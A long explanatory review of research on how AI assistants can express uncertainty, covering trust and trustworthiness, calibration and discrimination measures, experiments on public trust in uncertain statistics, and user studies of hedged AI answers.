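# How AI systems should communicate uncertainty without eroding justified trust

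## What is justified trust, and what kinds of uncertainty are there?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Users often can't tell which on their own. An assistant can help by stating how uncertain each answer is, so that people act on the reliable answers and check the doubtful ones. Doctors, statisticians, climate scientists and intelligence analysts faced the same task long before AI assistants existed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) reviews the available research on how they communicate uncertainty and how audiences respond.

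Suppose someone in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic asks an AI assistant what share of people in their seventies who catch the virus need hospital care. The assistant might say 17%, with no mention of uncertainty. It might say about 17%, but add that there is some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Or it might say about 17%, with a range from 10% to 34%. The numbers and much of the wording come from *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which showed texts like these to more than 10,000 people in 12 countries.

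A hospital manager who takes the flat reply at face value will prepare beds for one patient in six and may need room for one in three. From the vague hedge, the manager learns that the number may be off, but "somewhat higher" fits 18% about as well as 34%. An assistant could also attach the same hedge to every answer, and readers would soon learn to skip it. The reply with the range lets the manager plan for the bad case, but it could also mislead, because a range the model made up looks the same as one based on data.

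### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, though an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is the agent's actual competence and honesty, regardless of what people think. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) stresses that people may fail to trust a trustworthy model or may trust one that doesn't deserve it.

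Too much trust and too little trust both do damage, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. With an AI assistant, overreliance means following a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A measure that only raises or lowers trust in every answer, such as a friendlier tone or a permanent notice that the assistant makes mistakes, reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

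This is why more trust is a poor aim. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made this argument about banks, doctors and public bodies, and said in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." An earlier O'Neill lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), argued that trust is worth something to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Investors who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine against measles trusted too little. Polls can show whom the public trusts, but not whether that trust is well placed.

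The lecture on auditing adds that people can place trust intelligently only if they can use the evidence they are given. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which protects the doctor from liability but which many patients cannot understand. A page of accurate caveats under an assistant's answer can fail in the same way.

Justified trust is reliance on a source that matches how reliable the source is on the matter at hand. The specific matter is important because, as O'Neill points out, people usually have to judge a particular claim or promise, and they may have good reason to believe one bank manager even if they hold a low opinion of bank managers in general. Kerr and colleagues therefore asked their participants separately how trustworthy the number was and how trustworthy the people who had produced it were. A reader can doubt a figure and think better of the source for admitting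 that it is uncertain.

Users place trust in the company that built an assistant as well as in the assistant itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives. A statement such as "I am 80% sure" gives the user information about the assistant's competence but very little about motives.

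*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses of justified trust. Trust may be justified because the source is trustworthy, or because a person has good evidence that it is. According to the paper, the first sense is what ultimately matters, but people have to act on the second. The difference shows up in single cases. Someone who follows answers given with well-calibrated 90% confidence will be misled one time in ten, and that case counts as overreliance even though the trust was sound. Judging whether reliance was justified therefore requires looking at many answers.

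Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the model's quality causes it. If a user trusts a good model because its interface looks polished, the trust matches the quality only by luck. It would stay the same if the model got worse but the interface didn't change. They call such trust unwarranted even while it does no harm. Warranted trust changes when the model's quality changes, which suggests testing for it by degrading or improving the model and measuring trust before and after.

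### From the model's confidence to the reader's

For an assistant's statement of uncertainty to produce justified trust, information has to pass through three stages. The first is model confidence, the probability of being right that researchers can measure from the model itself. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's assistants, produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used these probabilities in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Another method is to ask the model the same question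 many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

The second stage is stated confidence, or how sure the assistant says it is, in words or numbers. The third is perceived confidence, or how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

Communication of uncertainty can fail between the model and its words, or between those words and the reader. To illustrate their method, Steyvers and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46 and then writes an explanation. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the probability that the answer is right at 0.95. The failure is probably between the model and its words, because a fluent explanation may not reflect the model's low confidence. Readers can also misinterpret words that do match the model's confidence. If the assistant writes "likely" to mean a 75% chance, some readers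 will understand it that way, while others will think the chance is only slightly better than even. In experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal scores were a much better guide to whether answers were correct than readers' judgments were.

An assistant expresses uncertainty faithfully when its stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence. Faithful expression can still mislead people if the internal confidence is wrong. For example, a model may be 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. If it reports 90%, it is faithful but misleads everyone who believes it. So we also need to compare the model's confidence with how often its answers are right.

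### Calibration and discrimination

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to rely on a model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no credit-scoring model that is right half the time. If an explanation shows that the model is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others, a loan officer can trust it more for those groups, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. The explanation helps the officer tell which answers are more likely to be right. Confidence scores can also help with this, and how well they do so depends on two properties.

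Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the claims given 80%, about 80% are true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

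$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share that are right. A total of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, the total cannot show whether a model is overconfident, underconfident or a mix of the two.

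Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{pos}N_{neg}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{pos}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{neg}} \Bigl[ I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(C_i = C_j) \Bigr]$$

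$N_{pos}$ and $N_{neg}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are their confidence scores, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Steyvers and colleagues omit the term for ties, but it matters for a model that gives the same confidence score repeatedly.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. All 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. The reader knows that about 30 answers are wrong, but not which ones to check. The table compares this model with two others that also get 70 of 100 right, assuming the reader has time to check 40 answers and starts with the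 least confident.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 12 on average |
| 90% to 60 answers (54 right), 40% to the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 24 |
| 99% to the 70 right answers, 95% to the 30 wrong | 0.28 | 1.00 | 30 |

The model in the bottom row ranks its answers perfectly, but a reader who takes 95% at face value will see no reason to check anything. Useful confidence needs both properties, and some scoring rules that developers use in training reward both.

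Lee and See drew nearly the same distinction for people's trust in machines. They call a person's trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do, and say it has good resolution if it rises and falls noticeably with the machine's capability. They add that trust has specificity when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

### Kinds of uncertainty

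A probability expresses how much uncertainty there is but not where it comes from. Van der Bles and colleagues first distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which the literature calls aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty concerns what nobody can know yet, such as where a roulette ball will stop, while epistemic uncertainty concerns what someone could, at least in principle, find out. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed but is still covered by a hand, yet the probability of heads is one half in both cases.

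The ranged reply about COVID-19 contains both kinds of uncertainty. For one patient in their seventies, the 17% partly reflects chance. The range from 10% to 34% reflects how little researchers knew about the true rate in early 2020, and more data could narrow it. When an assistant lacks knowledge, the answer may be unknown to everyone, or it may be in a reference book but missing from the model. "This is uncertain" covers both situations, but looking the answer up helps only in the second.

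Van der Bles and colleagues separate direct uncertainty, which is about the claim, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the accused is guilty is direct, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence are indirect. Medical reviews often report both. One review of a cancer immunotherapy estimated that treatment lowered the risk of dying by 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 6% higher, and rated the evidence "high quality" on the four-step GRADE scale. The reader learns that the treatment may not lower the risk of dying, and that the studies behind this finding are sound. A "very low" rating would have meant that the true effect might well lie outside the interval.

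People can confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk when a single label has to convey both. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence linking each to cancer is about equally strong. Many people take this to mean that the two are equally dangerous.

Research on public trust also classifies uncertainty by how communicators present it. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sort experiments into four types, two of which matter most for assistants. Communicators express technical uncertainty as a quantity (an error range, a margin or a probability) and consensus uncertainty as disagreement among experts. Researchers use the term "epistemic" differently. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis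 Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, list epistemic uncertainty as a separate type beside these two, whereas for van der Bles and colleagues a margin of error and a disagreement among experts can both be epistemic.

A topic can involve both technical and consensus uncertainty. One household survey estimated about 601,000 violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006, with a 95% interval from 426,000 to 794,000. A different survey estimated 151,000, with an interval from 104,000 to 223,000. Each interval expresses technical uncertainty. The disagreement between the surveys is consensus uncertainty, and it is larger, since the intervals do not overlap. An assistant that quotes only one survey with its interval looks precise but leaves out this disagreement.

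## Does the public trust a source less when it admits uncertainty?

Officials, scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this expectation in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. They measured trust in a number separately from trust in the people who produced it.

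### Four experiments and a news story

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A control group saw only the estimate. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings across the three topics, with trust rated from 1 to 7.

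| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not change trust in the source, and the drop in trust in the number was too small to distinguish from chance. The sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the source by about a third of a point.

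Psychologists usually report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. For the sentence, *d* was 0.75 for trust in the number and 0.28 for trust in the source. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the bare figure would trust the number more than a random reader of the sentence would about 70% of the time, and would trust the source more about 58% of the time. If the sentence had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

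In the second experiment, in which 877 people read the unemployment text, admitting uncertainty again lowered trust in the number but no longer lowered trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues also varied the amount of uncertainty. Some people saw a range half or twice as wide, and others read "slightly" or "a lot" in place of "somewhat". Readers did not reliably rate the number as more uncertain when the text admitted more uncertainty. Trust was a little higher with the smallest amount than with the middle one, but the largest amount did not lower it further.

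This is a worse sign for justified trust than a small drop in ratings, because people should rely less on a figure as its range widens. The researchers suspect that participants could not tell whether a range of 142,000 is wide or narrow for an unemployment figure.

In the third experiment, 1,200 people each read one of eight versions of a news article about a 116,000 fall in unemployment, this time with a very wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000. The word "estimated" on its own had no effect, even on how certain people thought the number was. Giving the range after the central figure made the number seem more uncertain without measurably lowering trust in it. Trust in the number did fall when the article gave the range without a central figure or wrote "±99,000", by about as much as it did with the sentence (*d* between 0.35 and 0.37). No version lowered trust in the civil servants responsible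 for the figures.

The fourth experiment used migration from the European Union because it is a more contentious topic than unemployment. Its 1,050 participants matched the UK population in age, gender and region. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28, while the numerical formats had no reliable effect. Trust in the civil servants did not fall. People with negative views of immigration trusted both the number and the civil servants less, regardless of which version they read, but stating uncertainty did not widen the gap between them and other participants.

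Pooling the four experiments gave a more precise estimate. A range with a central figure slightly lowered trust in the number (*d* = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the source (−0.03). The effect on trust in the number was too small for the first experiment to detect. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21.

The field experiment ran on 15 October 2019 in a live BBC story about unemployment rising from 3.8% to 3.9%. Readers saw the new rate alone, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range included the old rate, so an attentive reader could have doubted whether unemployment had risen. Readers who saw the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

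This was a fairly easy test. The people who clicked through to the survey were mostly men with university degrees, and they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7. The BBC story also left out the sentence that had reduced trust online. It used only the word "estimated", which had made no difference online either.

None of the five studies found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so they don't support the idea that an institution can gain trust by publishing its margins of error.

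### Twelve countries and a pandemic

All five studies took place in the UK, mostly using topics that were not emotionally charged. Kerr and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on those studies, repeated the comparison in spring 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the COVID-19 text described earlier, in which 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care.

On a seven-point scale, the range from 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no reliable effect on trust in its producers. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its producers by 0.12. With so many participants, even tiny effects can be distinguished from chance. Which text people read accounted for 0.6% of the variation in their trust in the number and 0.1% in their trust in its producers.

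Countries differed more in their general level of trust than in their reaction to uncertainty. People in Japan and France trusted the source less than others did, whichever text they read. The range reduced trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere. The Japanese and the French did not react this way, although they, like South Koreans, score high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty.

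In a second study, Kerr and colleagues asked whether people accept uncertainty more readily when it concerns the future. They gave 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of COVID-19 deaths per day in the past week, 555 with a range from 439 to 698, or a projection for the coming week, 591 with a range from 371 to 1,081. The pattern was the same for both. Expressing the uncertainty in a sentence lowered trust in the number (*d* = 0.25), giving a range did not, and neither affected trust in the source.

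However, the range did not make either number seem more uncertain. People who were told that next week's deaths might reach 1,081 a day rated the projection no less certain than did people who saw only the figure 591. The range may have left trust intact in this study because it made little impression on people.

### Are numbers safer than words?

Both teams recommend ranges over verbal statements, but in their experiments only the ranges showed readers how far off the figure could be. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of using numbers instead of words. Kerr and colleagues give this warning about their own results, and link the loss of trust to ambiguity aversion, people's preference for known risks over unknown ones. Neither team ran the cleaner test of comparing "between 10% and 34%" with words that give the same limits, such as "somewhere between one in ten and one in three".

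In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number was lower with verbal phrases than with numerical ranges (3.56 against 4.20). Words like "slightly" and "a lot" conveyed the rough size of the uncertainty, but "slightly higher" set no limit on it. In the third experiment, numbers in the form "±99,000" also reduced trust in the figure. So it is safer to conclude that a central figure with explicit limits does little harm to trust than that numbers in general are harmless.

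Some verbal statements of uncertainty have also maintained or raised trust, and those tend to give a reason for the uncertainty. Galvão and Mitchell (2023), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, told people that an estimate of UK economic output was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available", and trust in the source did not change. Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018) found that San Francisco Bay Area residents trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations. Neither study compared statements that gave a reason with statements that didn't, so the reason may not explain the results.

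### Two attempts to sum up the evidence

Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review sorted the results of 68 experiments by type of uncertainty. The experiments had 38,947 participants and were reported in 48 articles and book chapters. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the harmful effects on belief, credibility and willingness to follow advice, and had no beneficial effects. Technical uncertainty, such as a range or a probability, had "only positive or null effects".

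*The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared four kinds of uncertainty in a single experiment. Each of 2,247 Americans read a news article about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food or the dangers of vibrating farm machinery. The article contained one kind of uncertainty or none. Only disagreement among scientists had consistently harmful effects, which were small and appeared only for climate change.

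The meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues, which covers 43 articles, found a less favourable result for communicating technical uncertainty: on average, it made attitudes towards the scientific claim slightly more negative (*d* = −0.15). Expert disagreement had about the same effect (−0.12). Neither affected credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty, raised credibility a little (0.09).

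The two summaries disagree partly because they combine results differently. Gustafson and Rice recorded whether each experiment found a statistically significant effect, while Guo and colleagues averaged the sizes of the effects. An experiment with 100 people in each group has less than a one in five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15, and would need about 700 in each group to detect it four times out of five. Many studies in the review had only one or two hundred participants in total. A small but real harm could therefore produce a long series of null results, while averaging the effect sizes would reveal it.

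In their review, Gustafson and Rice classify the sentence "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a gap in knowledge, and so attribute the losses of trust in van der Bles's experiments to that type of uncertainty, whereas Guo and colleagues classify it as technical uncertainty in their meta-analysis. The meta-analysis also left out economic topics such as unemployment and included many studies from the pandemic years that appeared too late for the review.

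Both results are less certain than they first appear. The estimate of −0.15 for technical uncertainty is based on only three effects. Gustafson and Rice's table also includes an exception to their rule, an early study by Johnson and Slovic in which giving ranges made the source seem less expert.

An effect of 0.15 is very small. A random reader of the plain claim would have a more favourable attitude than a random reader of the uncertain one 54% of the time, instead of 50%. Nobody would notice that difference in a single conversation, but a health ministry addressing millions of people might still care about it.

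On present evidence, a source that states its uncertainty neither gains nor loses much trust on average. The newest synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), looks only at trust in the source. It pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect. Twenty-three had null results, and the average effect stayed near zero in the seven studies without major design flaws. One common flaw was in the control text. Some control texts did not mention uncertainty, while others presented the claim as certain, which is a different comparison.

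### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Even when the average effect of admitting uncertainty is near zero, a source can lose trust in some cases, such as when communicators say they are unsure themselves. Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Communication of Scientific Uncertainty about a Novel Pandemic Health Threat*, gave a representative sample of 2,701 people information about a new form of influenza and a vaccine against it. Statements such as "We are not exactly sure how effective" the vaccine will be lowered trust in the communicators. This wording describes the evidence, but it also reflects poorly on the speakers.

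Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished uncertain advice from an adviser's lack of confidence. In 11 studies, people received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones. But people did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a judgment that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer an adviser who gave uncertain advice over one who offered certainty. An adviser can apparently say "there's a 70% chance" with full confidence, and people seem to take that as a sign of competence.

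Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research*, described a scientist to participants as either high or low in intellectual humility, meaning a readiness to recognise that one's beliefs might be wrong. People trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. Part of the difference may be a penalty for arrogance, since the comparison was with a scientist who lacked humility. Being told that a scientist is humble also differs from hearing that scientist answer a question with "I'm not sure".

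Evidence from news stories is closer to the second case. In *Scientific uncertainty in news coverage of cancer research* (Jensen, 2008), 601 students read articles about cancer studies with more or fewer caveats. They found scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the article reported more limitations and attributed them to the scientists who had done the work. Their view of the scientists' expertise did not change. But a later experiment by Jensen and others, cited in a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, found that trust in the medical profession was higher when outside researchers raised the limitations, so it remains unclear who should voice a caveat.

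These studies are consistent with each other if people judge both honesty and competence when a source admits a limitation. A scientist who adds a caveat about the method can look candid without looking ignorant, but one who says "I'm not sure" may look both. None of these experiments tested this interpretation directly.

### The case against openness

Johnson and Slovic's *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1995) supplied one of the main arguments against openness about uncertainty. In three experiments, 669 people read an agency's estimates of the risks from chemical hazards, some of them given with a range. Many participants thought the agency more honest for giving a range, but some also doubted its competence. Johnson and Slovic concluded that the gain in perceived honesty did not seem to make up for the doubts about competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness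 of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision Making?* (2024) cites a study in which 66% of participants found a source more honest because it discussed uncertainty in its numbers.

Osman, Heath and Löfstedt (2018) argue in *The problems of increasing transparency on uncertainty* that the drive for transparency about uncertainty in the scientific process "does more harm than good". They were objecting to the plans of bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority, which has committed to publishing the uncertainties in its assessments.

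Later experiments give some support to the worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Kreps and Kriner's *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) found that Americans expressed less trust in scientists in general after seeing projected COVID-19 deaths as a range rather than a single number. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues' *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) found that people trusted information less and used it less when a label described the quality of the evidence behind it as low or uncertain. *Navigating doubt* (2026) found that people who learned that the effects of a new medicine were uncertain thought it less effective and were less willing to accept it, whatever the reason given for the uncertainty.

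Much of this loss of trust is arguably not harmful. If the evidence for a medicine is weak, people should be less willing to take it, and counting that drop as a harm assumes that full acceptance was right to begin with. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment figures. Many readers had probably never considered that these figures might be off, and trusted them less once they knew. An exploratory analysis of the migration experiment is consistent with this, since how uncertain people thought the number was fully explained the fall in trust.

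The reply works only if people adjust their trust by the right amount, and the evidence that they do is poor. In the experiments that varied the width of the range or checked whether people had taken it in, readers often reacted too little. They may react too much to a statement that doesn't say how large the uncertainty is. None of these studies compared how much people adjusted with how much the evidence warranted.

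Another argument for admitting uncertainty is that figures change, and a source that claimed certainty can lose more trust after a correction than one that gave a range. Osman and colleagues would have to weigh that later loss of trust against the immediate loss from admitting uncertainty.

Opponents of a policy can exploit uncertainty too, as tobacco companies did when they insisted that the science was unsettled. A numerical range at least commits the source to limits, which a general admission of uncertainty does not, but people can still interpret the range to fit their worldview. Americans did this with ranges about climate change and gun control in work by Dieckmann and colleagues, described in Gustafson and Rice's review. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that admitting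 uncertainty costs a source more trust when its evidence supports what the audience already believes, perhaps because people who welcome a finding don't want to hear that it is shaky. The migration experiment found no such pattern, but it measured general attitudes to immigration, not whether the particular figure fitted people's beliefs.

### From institutions to a conversational machine

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single texts. Gustafson and Rice excluded private conversations and studies in which people received several messages. A reader of the BBC story saw one range in one article, whereas someone who uses an AI assistant at work may read dozens of hedged answers in a day. These experiments could not have detected whether caveats lose their effect when people see them repeatedly.

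AI assistants also differ from the sources in these studies. Participants judged civil servants, statisticians and scientists, who have reputations and professional standards and who had measured something. When a statistics office gives a range, the uncertainty comes from the limited size of a survey and would exist whoever reported the figure. An assistant's uncertainty often comes from gaps in its own knowledge. An assistant that admits this is more like Gaertig and Simmons's unsure adviser than a statistics office reporting a margin of error, so the reassuring results for ranges may not apply. The evidence is somewhat artificial even for institutions, since Dries and colleagues found that most experiments used invented settings with no real communicator.

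People may not give software the same credit for honesty either. Readers can take a scientist's admission of a limitation as a sign of good character because the scientist takes a personal risk by making it. An assistant risks nothing by hedging, and its developer may have trained it to hedge to avoid blame. But who is speaking may matter less to users than this suggests. *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) reports an online experiment on a disputed scientific topic in which people's judgments of AI content appeared to depend more on features of the content than on the role the AI was given.

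Finally, the experiments measured trust by asking people about it. Participants did not have to decide whether to act on the unemployment figure or look it up elsewhere, and the researchers did not vary whether the figures were right. Ratings on a seven-point scale can stay the same while people follow wrong answers and ignore right ones, so an experiment on justified trust has to give people both right and wrong answers and record which ones they follow.

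## How do people react when an AI system says it is unsure?

People follow an AI system's answer less often when the system expresses uncertainty. This helps them if the answer is wrong or if the uncertainty prompts them to consult a better source, but hurts them if they reject a correct answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople cannot answer and search engines did not answer directly. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search assistant. The researchers took these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that four replies were right and four were wrong.

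One group saw the AI's replies without hedges. In a second group, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The replies were otherwise identical across these three groups. The researchers randomly chose which replies to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the reply was right. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use any other source they liked.

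| | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right, where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

These percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the bottom two rows do not average exactly to the row above them.

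First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people gave the AI's answer 67% of the time when they saw no hedges and 52% of the time when they saw first-person hedges. Some overreliance remained, since people without the AI gave the same wrong answer only 35% of the time.

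"It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction, none statistically significant. The direct comparison between this wording and the first-person wording was also not significant for agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that the first-person wording works better.

The people without the AI did at least as well as any other group. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies, and they spent less time on each question (1.6 minutes versus 2.1).

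### Would the same hedges help with a better AI?

The AI in this experiment was right half the time, so people were better off ignoring it. Most assistants are more accurate than that on most questions, and if a more accurate assistant hedged at random, most of its hedges would be on correct answers.

A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy from about 93% to 89% when the AI's answer was right, and raised it from 44% to 52% when the answer was wrong. As a rough estimate, if people reacted the same way to a better AI, hedges placed at random would stop helping once it got about 70% of its answers right. At 90%, they would lower users' accuracy by two or three points. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% on right answers and raised it from 33% to 48% on wrong ones, so it would stop helping sooner, at about 57%.

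This estimate compares hedged and unhedged replies within the same group, so it leaves out any effect a hedge had on how people treated other replies. In the first-person group, users got 75.7% of questions right when the reply had a hedge and 73.6% when it did not, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. A few first-person hedges may have made people more careful with every reply. The impersonal group showed no such effect on wrong replies without a hedge, where its members did no better than people who saw no hedges. Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison, so the explanation is tentative.

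*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the experiment by Kim and colleagues as one in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That is roughly true when comparing hedged and unhedged replies within a group, but comparisons between groups showed that first-person hedges did improve accuracy.

Part of the benefit probably came from people checking the AI's replies. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. They also based their final answer on the AI's reply less often when it was hedged (57% versus 73%).

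### Trusting the system but not wanting to use it

Kim and colleagues asked people afterwards how competent, honest and well-meaning they thought the system was, and whether they would want to use it. On a five-point scale, first-person hedges barely changed the average trustworthiness rating (3.86, against 3.90 without hedges) but lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant said the system was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could ...". Impersonal hedges did not lower willingness to use it (3.36).

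When the AI said "I'm not sure, but", about 21% of people attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% when it said "It's not clear, but". The impersonal wording more often led people to blame conflicting sources or a hard question. Gaertig and Simmons found the same distinction with human advisers. People rated advisers lower for being unsure, but not for giving uncertain advice.

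Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, which is the interpretation most likely to make someone check. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to avoid blame or to seem more human.

Developers face an awkward choice because the only wording that reliably improved accuracy also made people less willing to use the product. A company that judges wording by how often users return would drop that wording.

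### What can readers tell from an explanation?

Hedges placed at random cannot help people spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues studied how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones using the text models write by default, and whether they would do better if the wording matched the model's confidence.

The 301 participants read answers from three old models. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

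Model confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. People who read the default explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the explanations left out most of the information in the models' confidence.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 was right 50% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate the models' accuracy by less on an ordinary mix of questions.

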